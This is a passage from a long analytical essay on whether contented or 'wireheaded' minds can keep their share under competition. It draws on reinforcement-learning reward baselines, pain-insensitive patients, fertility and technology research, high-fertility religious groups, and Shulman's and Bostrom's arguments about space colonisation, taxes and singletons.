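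These results do not show that a good explorer has to be unhappy. Suppose a designer took the best comparing agent, added 1 to each reward it felt, and raised all its starting estimates by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Every estimate would stay 100 higher than before, so the agent would make the same moves and find the same food. With Dubey and colleagues' weight on comparison, the felt reward would now be positive everywhere: 1.04 for food, 0.64 for an empty square and 0.24 for poison. Empty squares would still disappoint the agent, as they need to, without being unpleasant.

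### People who feel little pain or worry

Jo Cameron, whom Pearce calls a genetic outlier, is the nearest human test of a raised baseline. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly worn hip that she said had never hurt. She got the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

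She has a common variant of a gene called FAAH, whose enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She is also missing a stretch of DNA nearby, in a region called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of four people tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related substances.

Cameron has had a long marriage, two children and an active life, so a person can function with her condition. But she has cut and burned herself many times, which left scars on her arms and hands, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She also often forgets words in the middle of a sentence. Her wounds healed quickly and she lived near a hospital, but an infected burn would have been much more dangerous for most of human history.

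Her case combines two changes that a designer would want to keep separate. Her range of moods is shifted upward, and she often gets no warning when her body is damaged. The same chemical system affects both. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* lists pain, anxiety, memory and wound healing among the system's functions, so a drug or mutation that raises mood through it may change those too.

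People born unable to feel pain show the effects of losing the pain signal alone. In 2006, James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and most had broken bones without noticing. The researchers had first heard of a boy who earned money on the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. Nothing suggests that these children were unusually happy, so their injuries are evidence against removing pain without a substitute, but little evidence about the effects of raising mood.

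Research on cheerful people is less clear. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman had parents and teachers rate the personalities of bright Californian children. Howard Friedman and colleagues reported in 1993 that the more cheerful children had tended to die younger. A later analysis found that they had grown up to drink, smoke and take risks somewhat more, though this did not fully explain the difference. But among 180 American nuns, those who had expressed more positive emotion in short autobiographies written in their youth lived longer. A large British study of women, published in 2015, found that happiness made no difference to death rates after accounting for ill health making people unhappy. If cheerfulness shortens life, the effect is evidently small enough to be hard to detect.

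### Where zero lies

A constant reward bonus may put a mind at little competitive disadvantage because it doesn't make the mind any happier. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) defines happiness by how far events exceed an agent's expectations. It argues that happiness can't be the reward number itself, because adding a constant would then change an agent's happiness greatly without changing its situation. With happiness defined by expectations, an agent that fully understands its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever constant its designer adds. On this view, a permanently blissful and well-informed mind is impossible. That fits Rayo and Becker's hunter-gatherer, but it is hard to reconcile with someone like Cameron, who presumably expects to wake up cheerful and enjoys it anyway.

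*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) raises the same difficulty about pain. If adding a large constant made all of a robot's rewards positive without changing its behaviour, the robot would still shout for help when injured, and it would be odd to say its pain had gone. The paper suggests that zero might be the point at which a mind would be indifferent between having experiences and having none. It also notes, as an objection, that pain and pleasure would still feel different to someone who knew exactly when she would die, and that a simple learning agent has no idea of death.

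When a task can end, the suggestion at least has a behavioural counterpart, because the agent's choices depend on where zero is. The agent in the earlier table quits at a bonus of −3 and lingers at +1. But a bonus that changes behaviour in this way can also make a worker dawdle. In an endless task, the bonus is harmless, but the agent's choices can't show whether its rewards are positive or negative.

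Other ways of setting the zero point of valence would make bliss harder to supply. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) models valence as close to zero while an organism's energy is plentiful and strongly negative when its reserves run down to their limit. If that is right, Bostrom's uploads, who earn barely enough to keep running, would feel bad whatever number an engineer added to their rewards. For language models, Williams notes that Ren and colleagues estimated a zero point on their scale of preferences, which let them call some experiences positive and others negative. That zero point applies at most to functional valence. The finding that euphoric pictures left these models' abilities intact therefore suggests that positive functional valence need not impair performance, but it is weaker evidence that anyone benefited.

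### What happens to a trait that costs nothing

If a constant bonus makes a mind happy without putting it at a disadvantage, selection will neither remove the happiness nor preserve it. Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that natural selection shaped human emotions solely through their effects on behaviour. Selection would not favour either of two minds that behave identically, even if one of them feels wonderful.

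The share of happy minds would then drift, as some lineages left more copies than others by luck. In the standard model of drift, the chance that a neutral trait eventually takes over a population equals its present share. If 30 per cent of minds are blissful, bliss has a 30 per cent chance of spreading to all of them and a 70 per cent chance of vanishing. In a population of 1,000 that replaces itself every generation, half the variation disappears in about 690 generations. That is around 17,000 years for people, but less than two years for software that makes new copies daily. Habib and colleagues report that the FAAH variant Cameron carries makes up about 26 per cent of copies of the gene. It may have become that common by drift or because it brought some advantage.

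Changes that remove pleasure more often than they restore it are a greater threat than luck. A complicated mechanism for producing pleasure can break in many ways, and few accidents would repair it. If one happy lineage in 1,000 lost its pleasure each generation and none regained it, half would have lost it after about 690 generations, however large the population. Software can be copied exactly, so such accidents should be rare, but developers often redesign it. They already subtract the average reward to help learning. If an agent's happiness depended on that average, an engineer could easily remove the happiness without noticing, because the only visible effect would be better training.

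Someone who cares about the pleasure can prevent its loss, and even a weak preference is enough if the pleasure puts a mind at no competitive disadvantage. Suppose that in each generation one in 1,000 happy lineages loses its pleasure, while owners, parents or the minds themselves restore it in nine out of 1,000 unhappy lineages. The happy share settles at 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. If the two rates are equal, it settles at half. A mind that values its own bliss would have a reason to check for it in every copy it makes. An employer who cares only about output would have no reason to check, or to object if someone else did.

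## Pleasure technology, falling fertility and resistant groups

A group that works as hard as its rivals can still shrink relative to them if it has fewer children. One argument is that entertainment, drugs and artificial companions provide some of the rewards of sex, company and parenthood without producing children. Birth rates would then fall, and the descendants of people who resist these technologies would eventually make up most of the population. The argument holds only if pleasure technology lowers fertility meaningfully and resistance passes from parents to children.

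Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to tune games and social networks to each user, and suggest that AI-driven sexbots could lower fertility. They write that even a pet may take the place of a child by satisfying the wish to care for something small. They doubt wireheading alone could cause extinction, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing it at once, but they think lower fertility, overdoses and self-neglect could contribute to a collapse.

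They also ask whether wireheading could explain why we see no alien civilisations, since perhaps nobody travels to other stars if bliss is available at home. They think natural selection would probably prevent this by favouring minds that dislike being stimulated, or that follow rules about what they ought to do instead of pursuing reward, but they worry that such minds might not spread in time.

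### How far fertility has fallen

Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, put the current American figure at 1.62. Their earlier paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), reports rates at or below one in South Korea, Singapore and China, which would make each generation less than half the size of the last. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that global fertility is now close to replacement for the first time in history.

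Smartphones and chatbots can't have started the decline in fertility. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* shows that fertility in the rich countries it covers had fallen below replacement by the 1980s. But American births dropped again after 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, and have not recovered.

### Television and video games

Some of the best evidence that entertainment affects births comes from Brazil. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared areas that received the Globo television network at different times, and found that women became about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year once the signal arrived. Most of the leading female characters in Globo's soap operas had one child or none. In the United States, Kearney and Levine estimated in 2015 that *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers, cut teenage births by 4.3 per cent. Other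 economists replied that birth trends already differed in the areas where the show became popular. Both effects, if real, probably came from what the programmes showed about family life, rather than from people watching television instead of having sex.

Video games are closer to wireheading. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) used time diaries to study American men aged 21 to 30, whose recreational computer use rose by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week, between 2004–7 and 2014–17. Aguiar and colleagues used data on how men in different states and industries spent extra leisure to calculate that more free time alone would have raised computer use by only 22 per cent. They attributed the rest to better games and computers.

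They estimate that this improvement reduced the young men's working hours by 2.2 per cent, which is less than an hour a week but nearly half of the total fall. It had no such effect on older men and a much smaller effect on women. If a lineage's annual growth rate of 3 per cent fell by the same proportion, its odds against an unaffected rival would take about 1,050 years to halve. The estimate leaves out habit formation, so it could miss the effect of games that become harder to give up.

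### Smartphones

From 2007 to early 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares 914 counties where the network covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 per cent. Depending on the method, iPhone access reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent at ages 20 to 24. Myers and Hooper calculate that it explains 33 to 52 per cent of the national decline between 2007 and 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which had no iPhone, made no difference to young women's births until those networks began selling other smartphones.

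In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jenn Dowd objects that AT&T built its network in richer and more urban counties, which the 2008 recession may have hit differently. Myers and Hooper adjusted for such differences, but one of their two methods relied on the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) adds that under 6 per cent of American adults had an iPhone in 2010.

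Myers and Hooper answer that a phone can affect people who don't own one, for example if friends stop holding parties. By their estimate, about 27 per cent of randomly matched couples aged 20 to 24 would have included an iPhone owner in 2011, and births among those couples would have had to fall by 14 to 37 per cent to produce the result. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is doubtful because early iPhones had a slow connection and few of the apps that now take up people's evenings.

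*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) explains how even a modest number of phones could matter. Teenagers want to be where their friends are, so once enough of them are online, going out becomes less worthwhile for the rest, and the whole group can switch quickly. American teenagers spent 68 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 38 in 2019. Rugged land makes networks expensive to build, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used ruggedness to separate the effect of networks from that of wealth, and again found that better coverage reduced teenage births. In England and Wales, conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and 8.9 per cent a year afterwards.

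However, across 128 countries, they found no matching drop in births among women over 25, who have most of the children. Fewer teenage births may also just mean fewer unplanned pregnancies, and some of these teenagers will have children later.

It is also unclear whether phones replaced sex. In a national survey that Myers and Hooper cite, the share of 15- to 19-year-olds who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–19. The share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Phones may have contributed to this rise by making information about contraception easier to find, but that would not mean that pleasure crowded out reproduction. The argument that phones replaced sex fits people in their late twenties better, since the share of them who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 per cent.

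### AI companions

An artificial partner could replace courtship more directly than a phone does. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026) followed 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The participants felt better and learned social skills, and some became more willing to wait for a partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and said it left them less interested in human partners.

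Estimates of how common relationships with AI are depend heavily on the question asked. UTS (2026) cites a survey in which 28 per cent of Americans reported an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, the highest rate of any age group. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that only 1.1 per cent of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners explicitly described replacing human relationships.

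Fifteen per cent of Americans aged 18 to 30 who have a human partner also regularly use a romantic chatbot, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026). Frequent users have less stable relationships, but people in unstable relationships may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The study did not count births.

In July 2026 the Chinese government ordered companies to disable features that make users emotionally dependent on chatbots. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) connects the order to the country's record-low birth rate. But China's annual births had already fallen from about 18 million in 2016 to under 10 million in 2022, before AI companions were common.

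### Housing, schooling, contraception and marriage

The other proposed causes of falling fertility also have modest effects when economists study them one at a time. Kearney and Levine report that in the 2000s a $10,000 rise in house prices lowered fertility by 2.4 per cent among Americans who didn't own a home, but raised it by 5 per cent among those who did. Payments that add 10 per cent to a household's budget raise birth rates by 0.5 to 4.1 per cent. Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2008) found that American laws keeping pupils in school until 16 or 17 cut teenage births by roughly 5 to 9 per cent, about as much as Myers and Hooper attribute to the iPhone.

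American fertility is 23 per cent below replacement, so none of these explains the gap by itself. Hannusch and Yum (2026) point out that contraception and falling mortality played a central part in the decline over the twentieth century. People also marry later or not at all. EPPC's *The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships* (2026) attributes much of this change to technology and reports that American marriages fell from 9.8 per 1,000 people in 1990 to 6.1 in 2023. Much of that fall came before smartphones.

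Kearney and Levine think each generation gives parenthood a lower priority than the last, partly because there are more attractive ways to spend time. Work may be a bigger alternative than leisure. In a 2023 poll they cite, 71 per cent of American adults said a career they enjoy is very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26 per cent said the same of having children. If careers compete with children more than games do, people who resist the modern alternatives to parenthood won't necessarily be the most productive.

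### How family size passes to children

People from large families tend to have slightly larger families themselves. Collins and Page (2019) added this to forecasts of world population. In their model, fertility in rich countries rises because people from large families make up more of each generation and partly inherit the tendency to have many children. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in these countries would settle around a long-term level.

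The Price equation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. Large families contribute more children, so the average child's mother has 1.6 + 1.6/1.6 = 2.6 children, one more than the average woman. If a fifth of that difference passes to the next generation, which is within the range that twin studies suggest, that generation will average 1.8 children. If the variance rises with the average, the next two generations will average 2.0 and 2.2 children, and 2.2 is above replacement.

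This assumes that nothing else changes. Fertility in rich countries has fallen for most of the past two centuries even though larger families contributed more children to each generation, so changes in how people live have lowered fertility much faster than this kind of selection could raise it.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled a culture in which people take up lifestyles from their parents and from others, and some lifestyles lead to fewer children. In the model, fertility eventually recovers as the children of large families multiply, but it can stay low if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly enough. New games, drugs and companions could have this effect, because a family with a tradition of refusing television may have no defence against a chatbot.

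Resistance may not be inherited at all. Even among genetically similar mice, some gave up laser stimulation while others endured shocks for it. If resistance isn't inherited, selection can raise fertility without making anyone better at resisting pleasure.

### Alcohol as a test case

People have been drinking alcohol long enough for genetic adaptations to it to evolve. One variant of the gene ADH1B produces an enzyme that converts alcohol unusually quickly into acetaldehyde, which is toxic. Carriers tend to drink less and are much less likely to become alcoholics. The variant makes up around 70 per cent of copies of the gene in many East Asian populations but less than 10 per cent in most of Europe. Turchin and Denkenberger are therefore wrong to list East Asians among the peoples with no genetic adaptation to alcohol.

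Peng and colleagues (2010) estimated that the variant began to spread in East Asia between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago. They connected its spread with rice farming, which gave people plenty of grain to ferment. The variant would have needed an advantage of around 2 per cent a generation to rise from 1 to 70 per cent in about 8,000 years.

Avoiding alcoholism might not give that large an advantage. If 5 per cent of early farmers became alcoholics and had 15 per cent fewer children, like the Swedes with substance abuse, a variant that prevented alcoholism completely would gain less than 1 per cent a generation. Drinking may have been far more harmful then, or the variant may have helped in another way, such as by protecting against infections or toxins in food. Migration could also partly explain the variant's link with rice, since rice farmers took their genes with them as they spread.

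If alcohol was the cause, this is a good example of selection producing resistance to a drug. The variant makes alcohol less pleasant, as Tomasik expects, rather than giving people more self-control. The process took thousands of years, and the variant would not protect its carriers from heroin or video games.

### When a small group overtakes the majority

Religious groups can spread much faster than genes. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, keep television and most other modern entertainment out of their homes. They grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, or 3.5 per cent a year, almost entirely through births. Around 85 per cent of their children stay Amish. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, restrict internet use. In Israel, they have more than six children per woman, and roughly one in seven people raised Haredi leaves the community.

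Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a population and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other 99 per cent shrink by 0.5 per cent a year. With continuous growth, the two are equal when

0.01 × *e*^(0.03*t*) = 0.99 × *e*^(−0.005*t*)

which gives *t* = ln 99 / 0.035, or about 131 years. By then the group is 51 times its original size, and the majority has shrunk to 52 per cent of its own.

Now suppose some of the group's children leave and have families as small as the majority's. If a generation lasts 25 years and a share *R* of children stay, the group loses about −ln(*R*)/25 of its members to the majority each year.

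| Children who stay | Years until the two are equal | Group's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 | Nearly everyone |
| 90% | 154 | 88% |
| 85% | 170 | 81% |
| 70% | 277 | 59% |
| 50% | Never | 21% |
| 40% | Never | Close to zero |

The Amish growth rate already accounts for people who leave, so the Amish are in a better position than the 85 per cent row suggests. Mormons in the United States are in a weaker position. The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that middle-aged Mormons had 3.4 children on average and that 64 per cent of people raised Mormon were still Mormon. At those rates, 100 adults raise 170 children, of whom only 109 stay.

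A group could become more resistant as people leave it. If the young people most susceptible to the temptation of phones and parties leave, and that susceptibility is partly inherited, those who remain will have children who are harder to tempt.

But a high birth rate may not last for 131 years. Quebec's mostly Catholic population had about four children per woman in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s. The decline didn't require many people to leave Quebec or even the Church, because those who stayed had fewer children.

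### Whether the winners are more productive

This kind of selection favours having children and keeping them in the group. It favours productivity only if productive people have larger families, and that varies. In Sweden, men who earn more tend to have more children. In Iceland, Kong and colleagues (2017) found that genetic variants associated with longer schooling became slightly rarer over the twentieth century, because people who carried more of them had fewer children.

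The groups that grow fastest are not unusually productive. Amish children usually leave school at about 14. Many Haredi men in Israel study religious texts full time, so only a little over half have jobs, compared with well over 80 per cent of other Jewish men. These groups resist modern entertainment, but not all the time they save goes into paid work.

Low productivity may not stop such a group from overtaking the majority, though. If its members each produce half as much as other people, then in the example where nobody leaves, the group's total output catches up with the majority's only about 20 years after its population does. This assumes that the group's growth does not depend on the majority's help. Haredi families, however, receive state benefits, and most Haredi men do not serve in the army. A group that relies on others for income and defence can grow quickly while it is small,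 but it will have to provide more of both itself as the majority shrinks.

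## Whether contented minds can keep their share by saving, law or agreement

Blissful minds might not need the state support that Haredi families receive if they postponed their pleasure until competition ended or lived on investments while others worked. Otherwise they would need laws or agreements that made it safe to be less productive.

### Expanding first and enjoying later

In the simple model of lineages that divert investment to pleasure, a lineage loses share only while its rivals are growing, so it keeps its whole share if it diverts nothing until growth stops. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to space, where growth must eventually stop because probes can reach only part of the universe.

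Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that settle near a star, build more probes and launch them at other stars. He argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can wait to create the happy people until their probes have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

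Until then, the probes need to carry only instructions. Each one already needs an AI, star charts and a technical library, which might together fill many billions of gigabytes. An order to create happy lives later, or to obey messages that will follow, might add one part in a billion to that data. Data storage may weigh very little compared with a probe's fuel, engines and shielding, so Shulman suggests that the order might slow travel by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, or about four days' travel near the speed of light. These numbers are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a million times greater, the gap would be 10,000 light years, which is still small compared with the distances between most galaxies.

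The argument works only if there is a limit to how far probes can spread. Our universe has one, because distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to reach. Without a limit, faster probes would eventually surround slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them, however small the difference in speed.

It also needs accurate copying, which Shulman expects error-correcting codes to provide. Suppose a line of probes makes 10,000 hops between galaxies and is copied at each one. If one copy in a million loses the instruction to create happy lives, 99 per cent of lines still have it at the end, compared with only 37 per cent if one copy in 10,000 loses it.

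The Locusts' main advantage may be that they don't mind waste. They might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, if it wins them more galaxies than it uses up, and to stop as unclaimed galaxies run out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that minds with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use what they gain. This works against a rival that wants to make paperclips, because that rival also wants resources left at the end and might agree to a slower race. Locusts want to burn resources, so they have no reason to agree.

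### Whether the enjoyment arrives

The economist Robin Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning but said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Programming a probe to wait may be easy, but the minds that launch it must also be willing to wait.

Suppose a civilisation expands in all directions at a steady speed, so its resources grow with the cube of the time elapsed. After *t* years, they are growing by a fraction 3/*t* a year. If the civilisation plans to stop eventually and enjoy everything it has gathered, another year's expansion is worthwhile only if this growth rate is higher than the rate at which it discounts later pleasure. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it should stop after 300 years. To continue for 10 billion years, it would need a discount rate below 0.00000003 per cent a year. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is also unsure whether people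 would give up present consumption for benefits so far away.

Competition might favour minds that are patient enough to save. A reply to Mati_Roy's question *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that natural selection favours patience. He expects the people with the most influence in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then. But patient minds could be saving for any goal, including more growth. Christiano also expects preferences about what happens to oneself, in a narrow sense of "oneself", to die out. That would include a wirehead's concern for its own pleasure, unless the wirehead lived long enough to enjoy what it had saved. The paper *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges each premise of his wider argument that people who care about the distant future will shape it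 well.

Human experience with long plans is discouraging. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that large, slow projects tend to lose to fast experiments, and that rich families often lose their wealth within three generations. Religious and ideological movements are a partial exception, because they put great effort into teaching the young. This evidence is weaker for software, which, unlike a family, can copy its goals exactly.

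A lineage that postpones pleasure for thousands of years may also lose interest in it. Carlsmith warns that competition can favour minds that come to value growth or power for its own sake. On Earth, the competition has no clear end point, such as reaching the last galaxy, so a lineage could always find a reason to work a little longer. A mind whose pleasure does not interfere with its work avoids this problem because it need not wait.

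### Living on capital

Owners of capital can enjoy themselves now if others work for them. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. Similarly, a wirehead could own machines that earned money, defended it and spent it on keeping the wirehead blissful. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but that this alone doesn't make their values uncompetitive.

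Suppose a wirehead owns $1 million, earns 5 per cent a year, spends $10,000 a year on its implant, electricity and repairs, and reinvests the rest. A rival starts with the same amount and earns the same return, but reinvests all of it. The long-run outcome depends on how fast the wirehead's expenses rise.

| Annual rise in expenses | Capital needed to pay them for ever | Wirehead's long-run wealth compared with its rival's |
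|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | 80% |
| 3% | $500,000 | 50% |
| 4% | $1,000,000 | Close to zero |
| 5% | No amount is enough | Nothing left after 100 years |

If its expenses stay the same, the wirehead in effect sets aside $200,000 to pay for its bliss for ever, and the other $800,000 grows as fast as its rival's money. Its share therefore shrinks but eventually levels off. It does much better than a lineage that diverts a constant percentage of its investment, because its fixed expenses take up an ever smaller part of its growing fortune.

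The wirehead must start with enough capital, and it must want to reinvest money that it doesn't need for pleasure. Each blissful copy it makes of itself adds to its expenses, which could also rise quickly if multiplying uploads bid up the price of electricity. But cheap uploaded workers should increase the income of anyone who owns power stations and computers. Blissful minds that owned nothing would have none of this income to help cover their expenses.

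### How owners could lose their share

Bostrom doubts that property and free markets would be enough to protect minds with hobbies. Productive minds might take the others' property in a coup, through many small raids, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. The less productive could steal too, but he expects them to lose more than they gain. If thieves took even 1 per cent of a wirehead's capital each year, its wealth would halve every 69 years relative to that of a rival that lost nothing.

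Values could also drift. Some blissful minds, or their offspring, might come to prefer endless work, and Bostrom notes that the number of blissful minds would then shrink unless at least as many minds changed in the opposite direction. He suggests that before altering itself, an upload could make a "safety pact" giving a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse any change it would not have approved of beforehand. The pact might take time and money that a less careful rival would save.

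His other doubt is that nobody may pay to keep the happy type in existence. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to ensure that happy minds exist in the distant future, and that $10 million would be enough. They would all be better off if each gave $10, but one person's $10 makes almost no difference, so each may leave it to the others and the fund may never start. This problem matters less for wireheads than for Bostrom's hobbyists, because a wirehead pays for pleasure that it enjoys itself, though it matters more for blissful minds that depend on charity.

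Even perfect property law would protect only what people already own. Nobody owns the other stars, and Bostrom expects the most efficient colonisers to reach them first. If blissful minds kept the whole solar system for ever but never left it, they would have one star out of more than 100 billion in the Milky Way. Bostrom would count this relative loss as a disaster, but a wirehead that cares only about its own pleasure might be satisfied.

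### Taxing the productive

Preventing purely productive minds from appearing would be very hard. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes to software, but minds also change as they learn and combine with others. Bostrom thinks preventing every such change might require a society in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

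Bostrom therefore proposes changing which minds grow fastest. A government could ban minds from outsourcing mental functions to specialised modules, but it would lose the work that modules do best. He prefers to tax this outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep consciousness and enjoyment. The minds that outsource could then remain useful without displacing the others.

The tax might be small. Suppose productive minds' wealth grows at 10 per cent a year and blissful minds' at 9.5 per cent. If each group owns half the total, a yearly tax of 0.25 per cent on productive minds' wealth, paid to the blissful minds, makes both groups' wealth grow at 9.75 per cent. With a tax of 0.1 per cent, the blissful minds' share falls from a half but settles at a fifth, because the payment adds more to their growth rate as their share shrinks.

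A single state would still have trouble keeping such a policy. Bostrom argues that competition returns between states instead of between minds. If a neighbour has no blissful minds to support and grows at 10 per cent a year, the wealth of the state with equal shares halves relative to the neighbour's every 277 years. Among fast-copying uploads, it could halve in little more than a year.

The government could end the policy much earlier if it expects to lose. Suppose it would feel unsafe once its neighbour was 10 per cent richer, which would take about 38 years at the slower growth rates. If ministers expect to abolish the subsidy by then anyway, they may do it now, while the two states are still equal.

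A local policy could last if attack were difficult enough. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because ships could not yet reach the islands. Space might offer similar protection. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage there at perhaps 80 per cent, and concludes that Locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so confident about space warfare.

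### Treaties, alliances and a singleton

States could agree to protect less productive minds. Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can sometimes cooperate without a world authority. Each state could also deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement. In future, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the software. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program could be fooled by an object containing very little fissile material.

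If agreement failed and war broke out, less productive minds might still survive by joining the winning side. Bostrom doubts that such a war would set all the happy minds against all the productive ones. Rival coalitions might bid for allies, and mind-scanning might let advanced minds prove that their commitments were permanent, so blissful minds in the winning coalition could be safe for ever. They would do best to bargain early, while they still had plenty to offer. Bostrom regards war as a dangerous detour, because the winning coalition would be much like the world authority that everyone could have created without fighting.

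Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. It could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself. Singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could tax and subsidise minds because it would have no rivals to fall behind. To keep control across space, it could send out only colonists that wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could delay colonisation until it knew how to make such colonists reliably.

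A singleton's power would be dangerous if misused. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no freer country to compare it with. Hanson adds that governments, like companies, may decay when they have no competitors. A singleton might therefore protect blissful minds less well than a treaty would, or might decide that their bliss was a waste of resources.

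Carlsmith compares the rulers of such a world to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least from Locusts. Assadi suggests cooperation between states may be a more promising goal than world government, but he doesn't assume either will happen. Three things might restrain competition: world government, cooperation, and a strong advantage for defenders. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance that the first won't appear, and the same chance that each of the others won't appear if those before it haven't, the chance that none appears is 34 per cent. If nothing else could restrain competition, there is at least that chance that competition, rather than anyone's choice, will shape the future.

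### How complete competition has to be

The spread of farming shows that competition can remove a way of life that people might have preferred. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they usually won fights over it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and some hunter-gatherers remain.

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, doubts that harsh competition leaves only one kind of winner. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. He also argues that competition produced kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. He expects similar cooperation to emerge among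 AIs only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power and good memories of who has cheated. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, sees a trend towards cooperation but leaves open whether competition or a central authority will decide the future.

The plankton example is evidence that varied species can coexist under competition, but every one of those species gathers its own resources. A wirehead would need something to trade before cooperation could protect it.

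Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated how strong selection must be to stop a population from adopting satisfying but harmful preferences. In each of 5,000 rounds, 100 agents each played ten games with randomly chosen partners. Each game gave both players a material payoff. An agent's satisfaction depended on how much it valued its own payoff and its partner's, and it could value either negatively. After each round, agents shifted their preferences towards those of more satisfied agents.

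When poor agents could not die out, the population settled into one of two states. In one, the agents wanted good payoffs for themselves and each other. In the other, they wanted bad payoffs for everyone and got them, which left them very satisfied and very poor. When Sandberg and Fabiano replaced the poorest 5 per cent of agents after each round, the poor but satisfied state almost always collapsed and only the cooperative one remained stable. When they replaced about 1 per cent, the population was a shifting mixture of both kinds of agent.

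Every agent's satisfaction in this model depended on its payoffs, so none was a wirehead. But the satisfied poor resemble wireheads in that their contentment doesn't help them survive. They lasted only where poverty was rarely fatal. Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic threshold for developed countries is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent, which would allow some minds that are content with very little to survive.

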